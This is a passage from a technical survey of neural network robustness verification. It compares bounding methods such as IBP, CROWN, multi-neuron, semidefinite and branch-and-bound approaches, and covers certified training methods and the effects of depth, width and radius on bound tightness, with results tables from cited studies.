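Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, therefore choose a group of only two or three neurons, from one layer, and derive joint bounds for these alone. To choose them, they borrow the scoring rules that branch-and-bound solvers use to decide which neuron to split. Even a group of two gives 4 combinations to bound, a group of three gives 20, and a group of four would give 72. They built the method into the complete verifier Marabou as the first bounding step and ran 344 robustness queries on fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of 14,100 seconds each:

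- With DeepPoly bounds alone, Marabou settled 202 queries.
- With joint bounds for a few chosen neurons, it settled 301.
- With joint bounds for nearly all neurons, it settled 94.

Running time can determine which version settles more queries. On a network with eight hidden layers of 100 neurons, the exhaustive version finished none of 100 queries and the selective one finished 98. On a small network with a softmax layer, where the exhaustive version could finish, it settled all 36 queries and the selective one settled 29. The gains also vary between networks. The number of settled queries rose from 33 to 98 on the eight-layer network but did not rise on another. These are counts of queries that a complete solver settled within a time limit, so they measure how much the better bounds help a search, not how tight the bounds are.

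### Semidefinite bounds

The conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0 exactly determine a ReLU's output. A semidefinite relaxation keeps the quadratic condition but treats the products of variables as entries of a matrix that must be positive semidefinite. This links the neurons in a layer, which the triangle relaxation doesn't do. Salman and colleagues note that the LP is tighter when a layer has a single neuron, but the semidefinite bound is tighter in other examples.

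Most recent progress on semidefinite bounds concerns Euclidean distance, where the permitted inputs form a ball instead of a box. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) gives a two-neuron example, the function −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on a disc of radius 1, whose true minimum is −1.41. Ordinary bound propagation uses the inequality ReLU(x) ≤ x/2 + 1/2 for each neuron, which holds on the whole surrounding square, and gives a lower bound of −1.71. The corners of the square lie outside the disc, so the sum of the two constants can shrink from 1 to 0.71, which makes the bound exact. With n neurons, the constant can shrink by a factor of up to √n.

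The newest version is by Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* separates two causes of looseness. Geometric loss arises when a verifier replaces the set of possible ReLU inputs with a larger, simpler shape, as IBP did when it turned the diamond of the worked network into a square. Functional loss arises when the linear bounds over that shape are not the best available. By their analysis, α-CROWN has no functional loss, so all its looseness is geometric. Their method keeps the slanted shape that a layer's weights produce. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, it raises certified accuracy over the previous best methods by 17% to 57.5%, or by 27% to 63.5% with branch and bound. The gains apply to networks whose training did not limit how fast their output can change, where the 2025 method was weak. They don't transfer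 to a box, which suits linear bounds much better.

For l-infinity boxes, the clearest comparison comes from two adversarially trained CNNs that several groups have used. Wang and colleagues report the attack accuracy and the first four rows of the table below. PRIMA is a multi-neuron relaxation, and SDP-FO is a semidefinite method.

| Method | MNIST CNN-A | CIFAR-10 CNN-B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds (CROWN) | 1.0% | 21.5% |
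| Semidefinite (SDP-FO) | 43.4% | 32.8% |
| Multi-neuron (PRIMA) | 44.5% | 38.0% |
| Branch and bound, stopped early (β-CROWN) | 70.5% | 46.5% |
| Branch and bound with cuts from a MILP solver | – | 49% |
| Branch and bound with inferred cuts | – | 54.5% |
| Attack accuracy | 76.5% | 65.0% |

The semidefinite method took more than 20 hours per image, while PRIMA took two to six minutes. The first row is not the LP value, so part of the improvement in the second and third rows may have been possible while still relaxing one neuron at a time.

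### Splitting a few neurons

The biggest gains in that table come from branching. On the MNIST network, β-CROWN took 21 seconds per image and certified 26 points more than PRIMA.

A solver can also add cutting planes, extra constraints that every remaining counterexample must satisfy. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) showed how to use arbitrary cuts in fast bound propagation and took them from a MILP solver. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) derives them from the search, so a cut learned in one part of the search can tighten the bounds in other parts. In the worked network, suppose the solver has proved the case in which a and b are both active. Any remaining counterexample must then satisfy t_a + t_b ≤ 1, where t_a and t_b are the yes/no variables of the two neurons. This cut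 raises the LP bound on the remaining cases from −0.5 to 0.

On the CIFAR-10 network this raised certified accuracy from 49% to 54.5%, leaving a gap of at most 10.5 points to the attack accuracy. On the MNIST network the 2025 method comes close to the attack accuracy. It also works on networks with 14 to 32 million parameters, where the MILP solver used to generate the earlier cuts fails.

### What a relaxation can express exactly

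Recent theory has clarified which limits of each relaxation would remain even with unlimited computation. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) asks whether some ReLU network computes a given function in a form that a given relaxation bounds exactly. For piecewise linear functions of one variable, such networks exist for all convex functions under the triangle and DeepPoly relaxations, but not for all of them under IBP. Under multi-neuron relaxations, they exist for all such functions, convex or not, and a single-layer network is enough.

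With two inputs, the triangle relaxation is not exact even for the maximum function. In the network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1, the triangle gives ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1/2. This allows an output as high as 1.5, though the true maximum is 1. Adding the inequality ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, one of the tightened single-neuron constraints described above, lowers the bound to 1. No ReLU network that computes this function has exact triangle bounds, so rewriting the network wouldn't help.

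Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that multi-neuron relaxations have a barrier too. They grant the relaxation the best convex region for each entire layer, all neurons together, and still find failures. In their example the inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and the first layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5), u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

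The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The input corner (−1, −1) gives u = (2, 0) and the corner (−1, 1) gives u = (0, 2), so any convex region containing the first layer's outputs also contains the midpoint of these two points, (1, 1). No input produces that midpoint. The rest of the network outputs 0 there, although its true minimum over the inputs is 1, and no constraint on later layers can remove the point. Scaling up the output weights makes the error arbitrarily large.

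Relaxing several layers jointly doesn't remove the problem either, unless the relaxation spans the whole network. If it spans only a fixed fraction of the depth, Mao, Zhang and Vechev insert layers that merely copy their input between the network's two parts, until no jointly relaxed group of layers reaches from one part to the other. Rewriting the network can restore exactness, but their rewriting needs the exact answer in advance, so it shows that this is possible without giving an algorithm. Splitting the inputs into suitable pieces also restores exactness. With their multi-neuron relaxation, branch and bound never needs more pieces than with a single-neuron one, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer. Existing branch-and-bound tools bound their cases with single-neuron relaxations, so they may benefit from joint bounds if these are quick enough to compute.

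A few special structures allow exact answers. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) studies sum-of-squares relaxations, a sequence of increasingly tight semidefinite relaxations, for one-layer networks. It derives exact descriptions for suitable pairs of neurons when every unstable ReLU shares inputs with at most one other unstable ReLU. The worked network already violates this condition at ε = 1 because neuron a shares inputs with both b and g. An ordinary fully connected layer violates it almost everywhere.

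All these theorems concern exact bounds in the worst case over all networks, whereas a certificate only needs a bound above zero. Salman and colleagues acknowledge that their barrier may not prevent low certified error, because training may find a network on which the relaxation is accurate. They point out that Gowal and colleagues reached the best certified accuracy of the time with IBP, usually the loosest method. The LP-trained networks of Salman and colleagues are consistent with this, with a full-LP gap of 2.8 points or less at every radius, though the ones for radii 0.3 and 0.4 classify only 61% and 32% of unaltered digits correctly.

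## Training that makes a cheap certificate tight

Salman and colleagues' LP-trained network had a far smaller gap than their adversarially trained one when the architecture, verifier and radius were the same. Certified training narrows the gap by including a verifier's bound in the loss, and it can make even IBP almost exact.

### How the weights adapt to the bound

Gowal and colleagues build their loss from the worst scores that IBP allows, which are the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for every other class. They compute the usual classification error on these scores and add it to the error on the unaltered image. Training starts with only the ordinary error and a radius of 0. It then slowly raises the radius and increases the weight on the worst-case error, up to one half. Training without the slow increase in radius gave clearly worse results.

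A training step can reduce this loss by improving the true worst case or by bringing the bound closer to it. The worked network shows how the bound can improve alone. Remove the neuron g, and give x₂ a weight w between 0 and 1:

a = ReLU(x₁ + w·x₂), b = ReLU(x₁ − w·x₂), margin = 2 − a − b

At the input (0, 0), the smallest margin is 2 − 2ε for every such w, because a + b never exceeds 2ε. The IBP lower bound is 2 − 2(1 + w)ε. At ε = 0.8 the smallest margin is 0.4, and the IBP bound is −1.2 for w = 1, 0.08 for w = 0.2 and 0.4 for w = 0. Lowering w therefore raises the bound without changing the smallest margin at this input. Gradient steps on the exact worst-case loss at this input would not change w, but steps on the IBP loss shrink it, and IBP certifies the input at ε = 0.8 once w is below 0.25. At w = 0 the classifier ignores x₂, so it loses accuracy if x₂ carries information about the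 class.

Training changes the network but not IBP's rule, so looseness depends on both the network and the verifier. This is why the barrier for layer-wise relaxations does not limit how tight a bound can become when training also chooses the network. One verifier can also be much tighter than another on the same network. On Salman and colleagues' LP-trained network at radius 0.3, the full LP was nearly exact, but Fast-Lin-type bounds were not.

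Mao and colleagues worked out how much exact IBP restricts a two-layer linear network. In such a network, every path from an input to an output runs through one hidden neuron and contributes a positive or negative amount. IBP is exact if and only if, for each pair of input and output, no two contributions have opposite signs. If the network has d inputs and d outputs and no weight is zero, this leaves only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the overall input-output matrix free to choose, or 19 of 100 when d is 10. For deeper linear networks, they also prove that, under technical assumptions about the gradients, a small step to reduce the extra loss from IBP never lowers propagation tightness.

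### IBP against an exact solver

Gowal and colleagues measured the result on networks with up to 230,000 ReLUs. They computed the share of test images that IBP failed to certify, then ran a MILP solver on the same networks for up to ten minutes per image. If the solver ran out of time, they tried an LP, and they counted an image as an error if neither method certified it. SVHN, in the last row, is a set of house-number photographs.

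| Data set | ε | Error by IBP | Error by MILP/LP | Gap in points | Robust images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% | 0.69 | 0.7% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 4.53% | 4.48% | 0.05 | 0.1% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% | 0.16 | 0.2% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.88% | 0.13 | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% | 5.90 | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% | 0.48 | 1.5% |
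| SVHN | 0.01 | 39.35% | 37.60% | 1.75 | 2.8% |

The last two columns are lower estimates, because a robust image that neither the solver nor the LP resolves counts as an error. On the MNIST network at radius 0.1, PGD found adversarial examples for 2.11% of images, so the exact error is between 2.11% and 2.23% and IBP's gap is between 0.69 and 0.81 points. Timeouts were rare on a small LP-trained MNIST network in the same study, with 3 in 10,000 images at radius 0.1 and 58 at radius 0.3. They may well have been more common on CIFAR-10.

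Even so, most of these gaps are very small for such a crude method. At radii 0.3 and 0.4, the gaps of Tjeng and colleagues' LP-trained MNIST networks were more than 50 times as large, although their certificates came from linear bounds. The two studies differ in architectures and training details, but this hardly explains such a large factor. Tjeng and colleagues' gap also grew with the radius, whereas IBP's gap is largest at the smallest radius on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, probably because a larger training box pushes the weights harder towards a form that IBP can bound exactly.

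Gowal and colleagues trained a small network on 13 points in a plane and plotted its possible outputs for one box of inputs. The IBP box was initially far larger than the set of possible outputs, but it shrank towards that set during training.

Their networks also improved on the best earlier certified errors, from 19.32% to 8.05% on MNIST at radius 0.3 and from 78.22% to 67.96% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. IBP training was faster as well. On the small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 8.5 seconds for adversarial training and two minutes for the successor of Wong and Kolter's LP training. (For their largest network, trained on reduced ImageNet pictures, a complete solver was too slow and only the IBP bound was available.)

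### Why tighter bounds often train worse networks

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that, with perfect optimisation, training with a relaxation that is always at least as tight as another would work at least as well. The tighter relaxation certifies every image that the looser one certifies on the looser one's best network, so its own best network can't be worse.

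In practice the opposite happens. The table shows their results for convolutional networks, each trained and certified with the same relaxation. The tightness score is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius on a normally trained MNIST network. hBox uses intervals for unstable neurons and keeps exact linear expressions elsewhere. "CROWN with IBP ranges" takes l and u for the hidden neurons from IBP.

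| Relaxation | Tightness score | Certified, MNIST 0.3 | Certified, SVHN 8/255 | Certified, CIFAR-10 8/255 | Continuous | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 28.9% | 29.0% | yes | yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% | no | yes |
| CROWN with IBP ranges | 2.15 | 75.4% | 27.5% | 24.3% | no | no |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% | 24.5% | 22.8% | yes | no |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | 23.4% | out of memory | no | no |

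The last two columns give their explanation. A relaxation is continuous if a tiny change in the weights always changes the bound only a little. CROWN's relaxation is not continuous because its lower line jumps between slope 0 and slope 1. Take an input x between −1 and 1 and a network that outputs ReLU(x + w) + 1. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1, and IBP gives exactly this bound. CROWN also gives 1 as long as w is at most 0. Just above 0, CROWN switches to slope 1 and its bound drops to w, which is almost 0. The gradient to the left of the jump is zero, so it gives training no information about the drop.

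Fast-Lin's bound in this example is (1 + w²)/2, which has no jump but is curved. To measure how complicated such curves can become in a full network, Jovanović and colleagues move the first layer's weights a distance δ along the gradient and write the bounds as a ratio of two polynomials in δ. They define sensitivity as the highest degree these polynomials can reach. For IBP and hBox the degree is 1. For Fast-Lin and CROWN, with M neurons in every layer, it can reach 2·3ᴮ·Mᴮ⁺¹, where B is the number of hidden layers minus one. Two hidden layers of 100 neurons each allow a degree of 60,000. That is only an upper limit, but high-degree functions can have many local optima where gradient steps get stuck.

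Five relaxations aren't enough to establish two causes, since any other property that sets IBP apart would fit the table about as well. Jovanović and colleagues got better evidence from a more controlled experiment, in which they loosened IBP by widening every interval by ω before each ReLU. Certified accuracy on MNIST fell from 85.4% at ω = 0.01 to 80.0% at ω = 1 and 45.4% at ω = 3, so tightness helps when nothing else changes. They also tested variants that widened the intervals less but in jumps. At ω = 3, the variant with the fewest jumps reached 73.8%, compared with 45.4% for the smooth version, while the variants with the most jumps got 11.3%, about the score for always answering "1". A gain in tightness can therefore be worth a few jumps, but enough discontinuity can outweigh it.

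They also tried to repair the tighter relaxations, for example by fixing CROWN's lower slope. Each repair tended to worsen another property, and none of the modified relaxations beat IBP.

The paradox is best established at large radii, because Jovanović and colleagues tested only 0.3 on the two MNIST-like data sets and 8/255 on the others. Gowal and colleagues found that LP-based training beat IBP training at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the only combination of data set and radius they tested where it did. Even at large radii there was one exception, a fully connected network on Fashion MNIST, where CROWN with IBP ranges certified 41.1% and IBP 40.4%.

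### Loosening the bound on purpose

Interval training lowers clean accuracy. *Certified Training* (2022) proposed an alternative called SABR, which reached 79.24% clean and 62.84% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with standard results of 66.84% and 52.85% at the time. SABR bounds only a small part of the permitted box. For each training image, it uses PGD to search the full box of radius ε for a point with high loss. It then places a smaller box of radius λε around that point, shifts it if needed to keep it inside the full box, and runs IBP on the small box. With λ = 1 this is interval training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training.

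Shrinking the box reduces excess width more than proportionally. Most neurons in trained networks are inactive and pass on no width, but a larger box activates more of them, so the average output width of a ReLU layer grows faster than the input width. A small box also aligns training more closely with reducing the ordinary error. *Certified Training* measured the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, between the direction in weight space that reduces the training loss and the one that reduces the ordinary error. The similarity was 0.56 for interval training and 0.81 for SABR with λ = 0.05.

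The loss on a small box doesn't bound the worst case over the full box, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the network is robust. The certificates are still valid because a sound verifier checks the full box after training.

Other methods reach a similar compromise with less machinery. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, define a family of losses with one adjustable number α that leads continuously from the adversarial loss at α = 0 to the IBP loss at α = 1. SABR belongs to the family, with λ as its α. Their MTL-IBP loss is simply a weighted average:

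(1 − α) × adversarial loss + α × IBP loss

A variant called CC-IBP averages the margins instead of the losses. For CIFAR-10, the best weight α on the IBP loss in MTL-IBP was 0.5 at 8/255 and 0.004 at 2/255. The smaller weight understates the IBP loss's contribution, because that loss is by far the larger of the two on a network that IBP bounds badly.

An older method, IBP-R, adds a penalty to adversarial training equal to the sum of u|l| over all unstable neurons, where l and u are the IBP bounds on a neuron's input. This sum is twice the total area of the triangles that an LP verifier would use with those bounds. The penalty therefore encourages networks that make the triangle relaxation tighter, but it doesn't require a good IBP bound on the margin.

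De Palma and colleagues compared training losses with the true worst-case loss on held-out CIFAR-10 images, using 15 seconds of branch and bound per wrong class to approximate the true worst case. The best networks came from losses above the branch-and-bound value at 2/255 and below it at 8/255, so choosing α to match the worst-case loss as closely as possible did not give the best networks. The result at 2/255 is more secure, because branch and bound can only overestimate the worst-case loss, so a loss above its value must also be above the true worst-case loss.

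De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, uses adversarial training alone to produce a teacher for a student network with the same architecture. The student is trained with the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty for any difference between its last hidden layer and the teacher's. The penalty compares the teacher's values on the unaltered image with a mixture of the student's response to an adversarial example and the student's IBP bounds. Averaged over six training runs at 2/255, this raised clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by a point, and the change in certified accuracy was within the noise.

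At 2/255, the teacher kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, but branch and bound with 600 seconds per image certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. The student's certified accuracy on those images was 64.4%, and it kept 70.71% accuracy under attack on the full test set. When the teacher was trained without adversarial training, the student's certified accuracy was lower than that of plain CC-IBP.

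All these accuracies are slightly inflated, because De Palma and colleagues and the 2026 study tuned their settings on the evaluation images, as is customary in the field. Differences of less than a point between methods should therefore count for little.

### One network, several verifiers

The new losses loosen the IBP bound on purpose, so the choice of verifier matters much more for these networks. *Certified Training* compares IBP, DeepPoly, and MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier that uses multi-neuron bounds, on the first 1,000 test images for CIFAR-10 networks with λ between 0.0125 and 1. At λ = 1 the three certified nearly the same share. As λ fell, IBP's share dropped quickly, even though training used the IBP bound, and DeepPoly's dropped more slowly. MN-BaB's share rose at first, because the networks became more accurate, and fell only when λ was too small. The same pattern appeared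 at 2/255 and 8/255 and was stronger in narrower networks.

When *Certified Training* computed the worst-case loss with DeepPoly instead of IBP, the loss fell considerably for the SABR network but did not fall for the interval-trained one. A tighter verifier therefore doesn't help on a network for which a looser one already gives tight bounds.

De Palma and colleagues report certified accuracy under both IBP and branch and bound for one network trained with the new methods, their MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with α = 0.5. The IBP certificate is still nearly as good as the stronger one, certifying 34.61% of images compared with 35.44% for branch and bound at up to 1,800 seconds per image. The gap between IBP and exact verification is therefore at least 0.83 points, compared with at least 0.48 for Gowal and colleagues' interval-trained network at the same radius.

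The gap is wider at smaller radii and smaller α, but adding CROWN-type bounds can keep it moderate. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, De Palma and colleagues' networks beat the best earlier certified accuracy at radius 1/255, which was 22.16%, even with incomplete verifiers. Branch and bound certified 26.39% for their CC-IBP network, so incomplete bounds on that network fell less than 4.3 points short.

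Branch and bound also misses some robust images. The 2026 study provides the fairest comparison because it uses one architecture, one verifier and a limit of 600 seconds per image for every method. The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack and average certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The difference between them is an upper limit on the share of images that are robust but that branch and bound fails to certify. CC-IBP with a teacher is the distillation method.

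| Training | Attack, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Difference | Attack, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP-R | 67.53% | 60.84% | 6.69 | – | – | – |
| SABR | 68.25% | 63.54% | 4.71 | 36.03% | 35.16% | 0.87 |
| MTL-IBP | 68.71% | 63.21% | 5.50 | 36.09% | 35.06% | 1.03 |
| CC-IBP | 69.03% | 63.51% | 5.52 | 36.06% | 34.89% | 1.17 |
| CC-IBP with a teacher | 70.62% | 64.43% | 6.19 | 36.40% | 35.05% | 1.35 |

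At 8/255 the four methods leave about one percentage point unresolved, so robust accuracy is known almost exactly. At 2/255 they leave 5 to 7 points. The interval-trained network that Mao, Balauca and Vechev tested at 2/255 left almost nothing unresolved, but it was much less accurate under attack. The differences between neighbouring rows in the table are too small to rank the methods, but the difference between the two radii is clear.

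### Does a robust network need to be tight?

Mao and colleagues directly measured local propagation tightness for five training methods on the same four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10. COLT, also in the table, runs its attacks inside relaxed regions of the hidden layers and uses no interval bounds. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications.

| Training | Tightness, 2/255 | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Tightness, 8/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
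|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.001 | 81.2% | – | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

At radius 2/255, the IBP box is about a thousand times too wide for the adversarially trained network but only a quarter too wide for the interval-trained one. At both radii, clean accuracy falls with every increase in tightness.

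Mao and colleagues infer that high tightness is generally unnecessary for robustness. The table's results at 2/255 support this. SABR has less than a quarter of the interval-trained network's tightness, but its certified accuracy is 6.4 points higher. IBP-R has a tightness of 0.033, so its IBP box is 30 times too wide, yet it has the highest certified accuracy in the table. Other groups trained and verified the IBP-R and COLT networks, so those figures are less certain than the ones for SABR and IBP.

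At 8/255 the order is reversed, and the tighter methods certify more images on this network. The two methods with a tightness above 0.9 certify about 31% of images, while COLT and IBP-R, both with a tightness below 0.13, certify 3 to 4.5 percentage points fewer.

Mao and colleagues found the same change when they trained a smaller network with PGD, SABR and IBP at radii from 0.00001 to 0.05. PGD training hardly affected tightness, while SABR and IBP raised it with the radius until it reached 0.98. The extra tightness reduced certified accuracy at radii up to 0.005 (slightly more than 1/255) and increased it from 0.01 onwards (about 2.6/255). They also found that tightness depends mainly on λε, the radius of the box that SABR bounds, and much less on ε itself. This agrees with the values of α that De Palma and colleagues chose, which were tiny at 2/255 and large at 8/255.

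These experiments count only what a verifier could prove, so tightness may be needed at 8/255 partly because current solvers are limited. A solver that handled more unstable neurons would presumably move the crossover to a larger radius. The result for the TinyImageNet teacher in the 2026 study is a small step in that direction. The teacher had only adversarial training and a penalty on large weights, yet branch and bound certified 17.4% of its first 500 images at 1/255, compared with 32.6% for the student.

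Branch and bound takes longer on less tight networks. De Palma estimated how long it would take for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images by timing the first 500. At 2/255 the estimate is 20 hours for the plain CC-IBP network and 30 hours for the more accurate student, which took only about 4.5 hours to train. At 8/255, where α is 0.5 and the networks are tighter, the estimates are 1.7 and 3 hours.

The benefit of solver time also depends on the radius. For the MTL-IBP network at 8/255, branch and bound adds less than a point to the IBP certificate. At 2/255, the certified accuracies above 60% depend on the solver, since IBP certifies few images on networks with such low tightness. This reliance on the solver matters most when each new input must be certified as it arrives. At 2/255, verifying the student takes an average of 11 seconds per image and the full ten minutes for some images, which De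 Palma concedes rules out certifying individual inputs in real time.

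## Depth, width and radius

Training largely determines how loose a fast certificate is, but the network's depth and width and the test radius matter too. Their effects are easiest to calculate for IBP on networks without ReLUs, where propagation tightness (the width of the true output box divided by the width of the IBP box) has an exact formula.

### Cancellations that IBP loses

Mao and colleagues extend the two-layer formula for the half-widths of the two output boxes to a linear network with weight matrices W₁ to W_L:

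true box: |W_L ⋯ W₂W₁| ε, IBP box: |W_L| ⋯ |W₂| |W₁| ε

Suppose that both layers of a two-layer network use the matrix W with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each layer then outputs the sum and the difference of its two inputs, and the products are

W W = rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), |W| |W| = rows (2, 2) and (2, 2)

The first output is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁. Its true half-width is 2ε and its IBP half-width is 4ε, so the tightness is 0.5. Each further pair of these layers doubles the true half-width and quadruples the IBP half-width, so the tightness is 0.25 after four layers and 0.125 after six.

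### Networks before training

Mao and colleagues calculated the average effect for random weights from a normal distribution around zero, a common starting point for training. In a two-layer network with n hidden neurons, n paths lead from each input to each output, and each path contributes the product of two random weights. IBP adds up the sizes of these contributions, so its box grows in proportion to n. In the true box, positive and negative contributions partly cancel, and their sum grows only like √n. For large n, the ratio of the average widths is about

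√(π/(2n))

The tightness is 0.125 for 100 hidden neurons and 0.056 for 500. The second figure is roughly the tightness at the second-to-last layer of CNN7, the seven-layer convolutional network used in most studies of certified training. With a single hidden neuron, the tightness is 1 because nothing can cancel.

Depth loosens the bounds more than width does. Mao and colleagues prove that the tightness of an L-layer network is at most the two-layer value for its narrowest hidden layer, raised to the power L/2 (rounded down). With six layers and at least 500 neurons in every hidden layer, this upper limit is 0.056³, or about 0.0002, so the IBP box is more than 5,000 times too wide.

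The true figure is much lower still, because the proof groups the layers into pairs and ignores any cancellation between pairs. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, studied random orthogonal layers, which only rotate or reflect their input. Several such layers in a row amount to one, so the true box is about as wide after six layers as after one. The IBP box grows by a factor of about √(2n/π) in every layer of n neurons, which is 17.8 for n = 500. After six layers the tightness is therefore about 17.8⁻⁵, or 6 × 10⁻⁷. Krukowski and colleagues call this growth the wrapping effect, a term from the study of differential equations, where enclosing a moving set in a new box at every time step inflates the box in the same way.

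ReLUs change the two-layer result only by a constant factor. With random weights, each ReLU is inactive with probability one half, so about half the paths disappear and tightness rises by a factor of √2. Mao and colleagues simulated this on a fully connected and a convolutional network and got factors of 1.417 and 1.423. In untrained versions of CNN7, tightness also fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, with or without ReLUs.

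Smaller starting weights shrink the IBP box, but they shrink the true box by the same factor, so the tightness stays the same. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) shows that IBP bounds explode in an untrained convolutional network, and certified training now generally starts from weights that keep the width of the IBP box constant from layer to layer. Mao and colleagues found that, with these starting weights, the IBP loss barely changed with network width and improved slightly with depth, while the tightness fell by orders of magnitude.

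### When IBP is exact

IBP is exact for a two-layer linear network only if all paths between a given input and a given output contribute with the same sign. If no weight is zero, every hidden neuron must then have the same pattern of signs across the inputs, or the opposite pattern. For example, if one neuron adds two pixels, no other neuron may take their difference. The matrix W above breaks this rule in its first layer, so IBP cannot be exact with any second layer that has no zero weights.

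An image classifier would normally need both neurons that take sums, to measure brightness, and neurons that take differences, to detect edges. The restriction also applies to the overall input-output matrix. For any two inputs and any two outputs, the product of the four signs must be positive, so few signs can be chosen freely.

Networks can avoid the restriction in a few ways. Non-negative weights always satisfy the sign condition, but they severely limit what a network can compute. Zero weights remove paths, so a layer that copies its inputs passes a box on unchanged. In a ReLU network, only the neurons active at an image affect local tightness there, so neurons with conflicting sign patterns don't reduce it as long as they are active for different images.

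Width also matters because a narrow layer widens even the exact output box. Mao and colleagues show this with a linear network that compresses its input to k numbers and then reconstructs it. If the data have only k independent directions, the network can reconstruct every point perfectly, but it can't reconstruct a box. For inputs with many dimensions and a random choice of directions, the exact output box is about √(2k/π) times as wide as the input box, and the IBP box is about 2k/π times as wide. With k = 100, these factors are 8 and 64. The network preserves the box only if k equals the input dimension, because it can then copy its input.

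### Depth after training

These theorems describe networks at initialization, and IBP training changes a network greatly from that state. It gave a four-layer CIFAR-10 network a tightness of 0.80 at radius 2/255. By comparison, a two-layer linear network with random weights reaches 0.785 with two hidden neurons and less with any more. Depth and width might still affect how tight a network can become and how much accuracy it loses as a result.

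Mao and colleagues trained convolutional networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. To measure how well each network could fit the data under the IBP loss, they recorded the share of training images that IBP certified. This share rose up to seven layers and then fell, while tightness fell quickly up to seven layers and then rose.

Looser bounds therefore can't explain why the deeper networks did worse. Mao and colleagues argue that IBP training has to push the weights of a deep network harder towards sign patterns that avoid cancellation, which leaves less freedom to fit the data. The experiment used no exact solver, so it doesn't measure the gap at any depth. It does show that the exponential decline in tightness for random weights doesn't carry over to IBP-trained networks, whose tightness improved beyond seven layers.

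The only exact evidence on how depth affects linear-relaxation and LP certificates comes from comparing one hidden layer with two on the small MNIST networks of Weng and colleagues. The LP certified a smaller fraction of the true distance on the deeper network. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* measures certificates against an attack on MNIST networks with six and nine layers. With 100 neurons per layer, the full LP certified 24% of the images that survived the attack on the six-layer network and 27% on the nine-layer one. With 200 neurons per layer, its share fell from 38% to 34%. Each network was trained separately, so differences of this size may have little to do with depth.

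*Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022) reports that the gap generally increases with the number of layers. It tests semidefinite bounds for Euclidean distance on MNIST networks with four, six and nine hidden layers of 100 neurons. A semidefinite relaxation without the ranges l and u of the hidden neurons became loose at six layers and was looser than the LP at nine, while the version with them stayed much tighter than the LP at every depth. The exact size of the gaps is unknown because the reference is a PGD attack. The comparison between the two versions doesn't depend on the reference, and it suggests that good bounds on the hidden neurons matter more as a network gets deeper.

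### Width after training

Extra width helped where extra depth did not. Mao and colleagues trained versions of CNN7 with 0.5 to 16 times the usual width. The share of training images that IBP certified kept rising, by less and less, while tightness fell gradually. They saw a similar pattern on MNIST at radius 0.1 with a fully connected network of six hidden layers, where they also report test results:

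| Neurons per hidden layer | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85.70% | 67.71% | 0.871 |
| 200 | 88.42% | 73.77% | 0.857 |
| 400 | 90.31% | 79.89% | 0.803 |

Quadrupling the width of a two-layer network with random weights would halve its tightness, and the drop would be even larger for a deeper network. After IBP training, quadrupling the width reduced tightness by only 8%, and certified accuracy rose by 12 points. A wider network can therefore have slightly looser bounds and still certify more inputs, because it classifies better and has larger margins.

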